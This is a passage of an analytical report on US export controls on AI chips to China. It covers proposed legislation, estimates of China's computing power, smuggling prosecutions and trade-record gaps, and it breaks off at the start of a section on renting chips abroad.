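Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons by requiring the government to notify Congress of planned sales to adversaries. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review a license and could block it (Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026)).

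The bill would also write some of the H200 rule's security conditions into law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). BIS could then no longer drop them by issuing a new rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

In December, negotiators put the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export, and the Match Act, on chipmaking machines. The text came out late on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that it would go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to final votes in both chambers. The new export controls were not yet law on December 9. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,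 Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the previous year's defense bill, but negotiators removed it in December 2025. Reporters did not list it among the three chip acts in the new bill. The H200 rule's conditions on American supply serve a similar purpose, although they rely on the exporter's own certification and BIS can change them at any time.

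### What a cap can measure

A cap limits the number of chips multiplied by their speed, while a limit on each chip restricts only its speed. The combined figure is closer to what determines how large a model a company can train or how many users it can serve. To apply the 50% cap, BIS needs records of how many H200s Nvidia has shipped in the United States, how many it has sent to China and how fast each one is. Analysts could use the same records to calculate the most computing power that licensed sales could add in China.

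That total leaves out chips that need no license. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a slower product that complies with the export rules, for more than $35 billion. If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, the limit for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, 3 million of them would have the combined peak speed of about 910,000 H200s, more than BIS approved in the first half of the year. No cap applies to these cards, though they would be much harder to link into a large training cluster, and orders can fall through.

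How well a cap measures the American lead also depends on what BIS compares China's purchases with. The 50% cap compares sales of one aging chip, the H200, in the two countries. The 10% limit proposed by the House Select Committee on the CCP would compare the two countries' total computing power. Suppose American companies had 2 million H200s and 6 million newer chips, each 3.5 times as fast, which together would equal 23 million H200s. China could buy 1 million H200s under the 50% cap, and those would equal only about 4% of the American total. To apply the committee's limit, BIS would also have to count Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips already in China before the cap began.

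## Counting the computing power China has

Researchers have to estimate how much computing power China has, because Nvidia does not publish a list of its Chinese customers, smugglers hide their shipments, and cloud companies rarely reveal who rents their chips. Estimates for around the end of 2025 range from just over 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. They differ mainly because they include different chips.

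### From revenue to chips

Most counts start with company accounts. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, lists earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' research among its sources in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The basic step in counting chips is to divide revenue by price. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in one quarter in early 2025. At an assumed average price of $12,000, that would be about 383,000 chips, and at $10,000 it would be 460,000.

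The analyst then has to work out where the chips went. This is fairly easy for the H20, because Nvidia designed it for China, although Epoch AI notes that a customer outside China bought about $500 million worth in the last quarter of sales. Nvidia did not report separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers how many it sold from its total sales to China at the time. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of the A100s sold before the October 2022 controls.

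Nvidia may also record revenue weeks or months before the chips run in a data center. It records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

Adding an H20 to an H100 as if they were the same would make little sense, so analysts convert each chip into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this formula:

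H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

If a chip cannot work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, so one H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 H20s before the April 2025 license requirement. These chips equal about 224,000 H100s by peak speed but about 1.8 million by memory speed, which matters more for inference. ChinaTalk acknowledges that peak speed is a flawed measure but uses it for lack of a better unit.

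The choice of measure also affects how quickly computing power seems to grow. Jason Li found that inference capacity, or how much work chips can do for AI agents, grew 4.6 times in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

Peak speed also leaves out software and reliability. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's chips at their rated speed, as about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but doubts that Chinese chips always deliver what their makers promise. Engineers in Shenzhen initially had trouble with the 910C, which supports this doubt. ChinaTalk also does not subtract worn-out chips, and Nvidia would not repair smuggled ones.

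### Epoch AI's ownership estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about 25%, or around 5 million H100-equivalents. These figures imply a total of about 20 million worldwide and a little over 1 million for Chinese companies.

The estimate covers chips that Chinese customers bought openly from Nvidia and AMD, and all of Huawei's AI chips. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It does the same for American developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power by this measure, although they use a great deal.

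Epoch AI revised the data twice that month (Epoch AI, 2026). On April 15, it corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That was nearly as much as China's entire official stock, but the correction would have changed China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

On April 30, Epoch AI added smuggled chips, which made a much bigger difference. Its median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, which it described as roughly a third of China's total. That would put China's total at about 2 million, or 10% of the world total. The smuggling estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's share could have been anywhere from about 8% to 15%.

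### ChinaTalk's count from supply

ChinaTalk published two estimates in 2026. Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, including rented ones:

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
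| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria trusts the figures for legal imports most, because the sellers are public companies. He estimated the rented chips with a simulation. It repeatedly picked a value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of chips in a data center in Malaysia, and added up the values. This method shows how uncertainty in the assumptions affects the total, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption. One of his assumptions was a multiplier to account for rented chips that nobody has discovered.

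The range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four sources would seldom all be at their lowest or highest together unless they shared a cause. So if the separate ranges are right, the total's range is wider than it needs to be for the 90% confidence that Zakaria gives it.

### ChinaTalk's count from demand

Nick Corvino approached the question from the other side for ChinaTalk, by estimating how much AI work China does and how many chips it would need. The calculation has four steps:

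1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000.
3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, it needs another 128,000.
4. The resulting 558,000 chips are 20% of China's total, because many others are in transit, in new data centers or in reserve. The total is therefore about 2.8 million.

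Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, because they send few, short requests, while businesses that build AI into their own software need about 50,000. His estimate for training starts from the chip-hours DeepSeek published for V3. He raised that number by half because he thinks Chinese developers have reason to understate how much computing power they use.

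The total depends mostly on the 20% used in the fourth step. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from figures others have proposed.

This step may also count idle chips twice. Corvino describes the 20% as the share of all chips in use at any given moment, but the 558,000 already include chips waiting for users or for the next training run. On average over the year, about 271,000 chips are running, and dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

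### How much the agreement counts

Corvino and Zakaria compared their numbers only after finishing, so neither adjusted an estimate to match the other. But their agreement is still weak evidence, because Corvino's estimate would have fallen inside Zakaria's range with any share from about 12% to 31% in the fourth step. That covers almost all of the 10–30% Corvino thought plausible.

The two estimates may also measure different things. Corvino describes the result as China's total stock of chips, including every chip it has ever purchased. Zakaria's total includes more than a million chips that Chinese companies only rent. Without them it would be about 1.8 million, and the two estimates would no longer closely match. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Together, the estimates make a total of 300,000 or 20 million look very unlikely, but they do little to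 narrow the range between 1.5 and 5 million.

### Reconciling the totals

The published figures differ much less once they cover the same chips.

| Estimate | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early April 2026 | Legal imports and Huawei's chips | A little over 1 million, or just over 5% of the world total |
| Epoch AI, late April 2026 | The same, plus smuggled chips | About 2 million, or 10% |
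| ChinaTalk, from supply | Legal imports, smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from Huawei and nine other Chinese makers | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | The chips needed for China's estimated AI work | 2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |

Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million falls to 1.8 million without rented chips, and to about 1.4 million without smuggled chips as well. Subtracting another 200,000 for the nine smaller Chinese makers leaves less than 1.2 million, close to Epoch AI's first figure. The match is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent confirmation, because Zakaria took much of the data on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI.

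The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where chips are. It puts 72% of the world's AI computing power in the United States. The estimate counts chips by location rather than owner, so a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would count toward Malaysia, not China.

An official Chinese figure is harder to compare because it could refer to 16-bit or 8-bit operations. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. At 16-bit, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's total for chips inside China. At 8-bit, it equals about 800,000.

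These totals also go out of date quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would reach about 50 million a year later.

### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who has also studied chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s during 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of that computing power would come from legally imported H200s and about 25% from Huawei chips. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Huawei chips that other companies illegally ordered from manufacturers abroad. He did not count rented chips.

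How this forecast compares with other estimates again depends on the unit. Blackwell chips such as the B300 each count as about 2.5 H100s at 8 bits, but a B300 counts as about 3.5 by TPP, the measure in the export rules. The forecast therefore comes to roughly 800,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including 480,000 to 680,000 H200s.

In late November, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) still placed about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, citing Reuters. If that figure is correct, Grunewald was roughly right about how many H200s Nvidia would ship, but Beijing had let perhaps a tenth of that number into the mainland.

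The Huawei part of the forecast is harder to check. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, but that was also a projection. Grunewald's categories also did not include the RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by October. If Nvidia delivered them all, they could add about as much peak speed as all the chips in the forecast combined.

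The computing power Chinese companies rent may matter as much as the chips they buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

### How much outsiders can see

Researchers can also look for data centers, but they find only some of the Chinese ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters through July 2025 and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. They left China out of their chart of clusters planned through 2030 because they had too little information. A chart of known clusters can therefore make the American lead look larger than it is.

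Satellite images help researchers estimate the computing power of the largest sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them and public sources to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI servers. They estimate that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

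### What one developer can use

With 2.8 million H100-equivalents, China could in theory repeat DeepSeek's 57-day training run for V3 in about an hour, but that total includes chips that belong to competing companies, are in different cities, run different software and are already in use for other work.

American companies have concentrated far more computing power in a few places than Chinese companies have. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus data centers near Memphis, owned mainly by xAI, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That was about half the computing power that all Chinese companies together had acquired through official channels.

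*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that success depends on how much computing power a country concentrates in a single project. It estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power. In its scenario, China pools about two-thirds of its computing power in one project. A government could order this kind of pooling, but engineers would still have to connect the chips or divide the training among distant sites. Reinforcement learning would be easier to divide than other training.

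Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel long distances. A reader replied that this delay is a minor barrier and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader has a point about a single large cluster, since chips in the same building can exchange data quickly wherever the customer is. The delay matters more when a company combines chips in several countries.

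Analysts comparing developers need to know who uses the chips as well as who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) began to provide data on use in September, with estimates for five leading developers.

### Comparing the counts with the goals

Counts of computing power are most useful for judging whether the United States is keeping its lead in AI resources. The House Select Committee's proposal to hold China to 10% of the American level would make such a count the official test. The published estimates fall on both sides of that limit. In Epoch AI's first ownership estimate, Chinese companies had about 7% as much computing power as the five largest American owners, while in its October estimate by location, China had about 14% as much as the United States.

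Epoch AI also found that China's share by ownership had fallen over time. That is consistent with the controls working, but the share would also have fallen if American companies had increased their spending faster.

The counts also give some indication of how much China depends on American chips. Zakaria estimates that Chinese-made chips provide about half of the computing power inside China, and American chips, including smuggled ones, provide the other half. Because those chips were acquired over several years, new purchases are a better guide to whether Chinese companies are switching to Chinese chips. Measured by the rated speed of newly purchased chips, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source in 2025, when the H20 license requirement had interrupted Nvidia's sales.

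For military use, a national total gives only an upper limit, because it does not show who is using the chips.

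## Smuggling: court cases, trade records and estimates

Smugglers don't report their sales, so researchers rely on criminal cases, trade statistics and what dealers in China tell journalists. Each source covers only part of the trade. These sources also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because those chips never enter China.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers containing Nvidia chips, made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor they called a "fixer". According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers, claimed to be the final user and sent them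 on to China. The three men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers to deceive Super Micro's own auditors and, later, US inspectors.

The Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports usually give this as the size of the scheme, but prosecutors do not claim that all of the servers reached China. The only dollar amount they give for servers that did is at least $510 million, for shipments made within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also say that "most" of the servers the company ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore assumes that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion did.

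Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

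On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Sam Shao, to the indictment, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao used his companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems.

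If prosecutors prove this, it will be some of the strongest public evidence that smuggled chips reached military suppliers. To establish military use, they would still need to show what the customers did with the chips. Sun's guilty plea settles his part in the scheme, but a jury has yet to decide on Liaw's, and no court has ruled on the total value of the servers that reached China.

### Other prosecutions

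The other US cases are much smaller. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China. Epoch AI concludes from a plea deal with Hao Global, a Texas company in that case, that 1,776 H100s reached China. They would be worth about $53 million at $30,000 each.

In September 2026, a grand jury indicted Greg Lui, who owns the California computer company EarthMade. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that he allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. According to the indictment, EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months.

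| Case | What prosecutors or police allege | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, United States | $2.5 billion of servers bought, and at least $510 million of them sent to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, and two other men charged |
| Hao Global, United States | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Plea deal |
| EarthMade, United States | More than $300 million of servers sent to China | Owner arrested and charged |
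| Florida case, United States | Four people conspired to export Nvidia chips | Charged in November 2025 |
| Thailand route, United States | Three people sought chips worth millions of dollars for shipment through Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |
| Singapore | Three men illegally sold servers that went on to Malaysia | Arrested in February 2025 |
| Taiwan | Employees of several companies falsified export documents | Searches and detentions from May to July 2026 |

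The information on the Florida and Thailand cases comes from two Justice Department press releases, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* and *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Defendants who have only been charged are presumed innocent.

Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, describes the Singapore arrests as an example of Chinese companies using other countries to get around US controls. One of the three men arrested was Li Ming, and the other two had links to Aperia, a cloud company. Epoch AI's entries for Li and Aperia add up to about 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million. That total is larger than in the EarthMade case, but the Singapore case has had far less attention in Washington.

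Selling Nvidia chips to China is not strictly a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors there rely on laws against false paperwork, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. In May 2026, they searched premises linked to three people. In June, they raided Super Micro's Taiwan offices, and the investigation spread to a distributor and a data center operator. In July, they detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents. Nvidia itself is not under investigation. Taiwan's government has considered making AI chip exports to China a crime, which would let prosecutors charge people for the sale itself.

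### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs statistics can reveal shipments that prosecutors have not found, because the exporting and importing countries keep separate records. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of servers shipped from Malaysia to China. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI inferred that smuggled AI chips accounted for about $3 billion, most of the difference.

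The inference makes sense because smugglers have more to hide in Malaysia than in China. An honest export declaration could alert Malaysian or American officials. Since July 2025, exporters have also needed a Malaysian permit to ship advanced American AI chips from or through the country, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). In China, dealers can legally sell chips that the United States restricts, so importers have less reason to lie about them.

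Epoch AI values the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion and counts them as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $3 billion would buy roughly 96,000 chips, or 170,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these could be in the servers covered by the Super Micro indictment, so adding the two amounts could count some chips twice.

There are also innocent reasons for such gaps:

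- **Origin and destination:** China records where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a trader in Singapore, who resells it in China, China will count it as Malaysian, but Malaysia will count it as an export to Singapore.
- **Ordinary servers:** The customs category includes general-purpose servers, which need no license for most Chinese buyers.
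- **Freight and timing:** Import values often include shipping and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These differences are usually too small to explain a sixfold gap.

The origin rule can also hide smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so it would not be part of the $3.8 billion. Epoch AI's figure could therefore be too high for Malaysian-made servers and also leave out many others that passed through Malaysia.

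*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, finds an even larger mismatch for Taiwan. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. The report accepts that the origin rule causes such differences and that the category includes ordinary servers, so it also looks at prices. In 2026, the average server arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia was worth $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. In one transaction in the EarthMade case, Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 per server.

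The high prices are better evidence than the gap alone, because they suggest that many of the machines probably contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis puts the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. But China also received some licensed H200s that year. If 50,000 arrived in eight-chip servers worth $400,000 each, they would account for $2.5 billion. The prices also date from 2026, so they do little to confirm Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025.

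Trade into Malaysia is even harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Smugglers may have bought some of those machines, but companies were also building data centers in Malaysia and buying chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

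### Records inside China

Lenders in China register equipment pledged as loan collateral, and researchers can also search these records for AI servers. Reuters found records of up to $270 million of AI servers and modules belonging to companies linked to family members and associates of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) notes that the records do not show whether the servers contained restricted chips or how they entered the country.

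One entry lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or about 966 trillion operations per second each, close to the H100's 989 trillion. But the H800 has the same speed as the H100, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a license until late 2023. A match with the H100 is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for restricted chips in six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and concluded that its total almost certainly understated the problem. A buyer who left the model number out of the documents would not be counted.

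### From known cases to a total

For its April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI started with a list of cases from indictments and news reports, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

The second adjustment depends on the detection rate, meaning the share of all smuggled computing power that appears in known cases. Suppose that, after the first adjustment, the known cases come to 130,000 H100-equivalents. The total would then be:

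| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | About 160,000 |

Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and uses a median of 25%. The median is based partly on research on tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about a third are. Epoch AI prefers these figures to those for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments through company records. This is reasonable, but no study has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling. This part of the estimate comes to 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

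Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the buyers' side, using the number of chips that Chinese dealers sell. Journalists had found dozens of dealers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in a year. It then raised the total to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

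The published median of 660,000 and range of 290,000 to 1.6 million come from blending the two results. The combined range is narrower than either original range, and it probably understates the true uncertainty somewhat. The narrowing would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors, but both use some of the same news reports, and the same chips can appear in both.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on the list. Epoch AI counted them separately because they seemed to have different suppliers. If Shao did buy Super Micro servers for Megaspeed, as prosecutors alleged in December, some chips may be on the list twice.

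### How the estimates compare

In a study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same year is about 169,000. The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents, at 103,000 and 159,000 respectively, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s.

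ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwell chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks Blackwell chips made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. It cites the B200 shipments alleged in the Super Micro indictment and a Financial Times investigation that found the B200 widely available in China that year.

These three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk projected Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's method for counting dealers. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three estimates.

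Nanos and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis's data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts but does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so if all the chips were Blackwells, the total would be closer to 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

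SemiAnalysis's estimate is two or three times Epoch AI's median, but it was published in late 2026, after almost another year of possible smuggling. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China, and the difference has been large for years. This method could catch smuggling that never led to a court case, but it would also count a chip as missing if it were in a data center that SemiAnalysis didn't know about, for example in Indonesia. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so other researchers cannot easily check how it handled this problem.

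Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips in China. If so, the Malaysian trade figures cover a secondary route.

### Nvidia's denials

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he repeated the denial in November. In May he argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in anyone's pocket. The weight is weak evidence against smuggling, because freight companies move heavy machines every day and the Super Micro case involved complete servers.

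Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Commerce Department in March 2026, a few days after the Super Micro indictment, to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials while Nvidia was seeking licenses to sell to China. In June, Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee to ask what records supported the claim of "no evidence". Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also cited a report by Culper Research, which alleged that more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products still depended on China. Culper makes money if Nvidia's shares fall, and its figure includes sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may be legal.

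Huang changed his position in December. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath in a House interview that some chips had been diverted. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

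Both statements could be true, since Nvidia could follow the law while its customers' customers broke it. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). But under BIS guidance, a company that ignores warning signs about a buyer may be treated as if it knew about the diversion. This is why Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). At the Senate hearing, Warren went further and said that Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and to investors (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

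Huang's admission confirms that chips are smuggled but does not help estimate how many. Nvidia could help improve the estimates by publishing how many chips it has failed to trace, even if it cannot say where they went.

### Why seizures and prosecutions are poor measures

Seizures and prosecutions rise with both smuggling and enforcement, so their number can stay the same even when smuggling changes a lot. For example, if smugglers bring in 200,000 chips in a year and investigators detect 25% of them, the official count is 50,000. If better enforcement halves smuggling to 100,000 chips the next year and raises detection to 50%, the count is still 50,000.

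Prosecutions also lag behind the shipments they concern. Lui was indicted in September 2026 for shipments in 2023 and 2024, and the Super Micro charges concerned 2024 and 2025. The wave of prosecutions in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about earlier years. It does not show that smuggling grew in 2026 or that stricter enforcement that year reduced it.

Rule changes also affect the count. Once the H20 needed a license, a sale that had been legal in March 2025 could be smuggling in May. Epoch AI thinks this helped increase smuggling in 2025. Abolishing the controls would reduce the number of smuggling cases, but it would defeat the goal of keeping chips out of China.

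Prosecutions are a bad way to tell whether total smuggling is going up or down, but they can break up a network, deter others and give researchers details that no statistical model could supply, such as the fake servers.

### Better measures

The price of restricted chips in China is more useful, because it reflects how hard they are to get. Epoch AI reports that dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers originally priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%. At double the price, a Chinese company gets half as much computing power for its money, so the controls raise its costs even when smuggling succeeds.

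Analysts would have to compare prices in China with prices elsewhere on the same date, since a worldwide shortage raises both. They would also need a rough idea of how many chips were sold. If the premium in China rises while sales fall, enforcement is probably working. If the premium and sales both rise, demand may just be growing. Beijing's policies also affect prices, and its delays on H200 imports probably helped to raise them on the mainland.

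Another useful measure is the share of exported chips that nobody can find. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia located about 86,000 of them, so about 37% were unaccounted for. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a data center, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been smuggled. One suspicious company is weak evidence about buyers in general. If inspectors checked a random sample of large buyers each year, they could estimate the share of missing chips for a whole country and see whether it was falling. They would have to switch the servers on, because the fake servers in the Super Micro case looked real.

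Trade gaps can also show a trend if researchers calculate them the same way every year, because many of the innocent causes, such as the difference between origin and destination, should have a similar effect each time. If the gap suddenly grew for expensive servers but not for cheap ones, it would be hard to explain without AI chips, though researchers would still have to subtract licensed sales before calling the rest smuggling.

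## Renting chips abroad: the remote access rule and its evidence

Chinese companies have rented large numbers of Nvidia chips that they could not have imported without a license. Another company owned the chips, kept them in a country such as Malaysia or Japan, and gave the Chinese customer access over a network. US export controls barely restricted this trade until November 19, 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for data centers abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies in large quantities.

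### Why renting was legal

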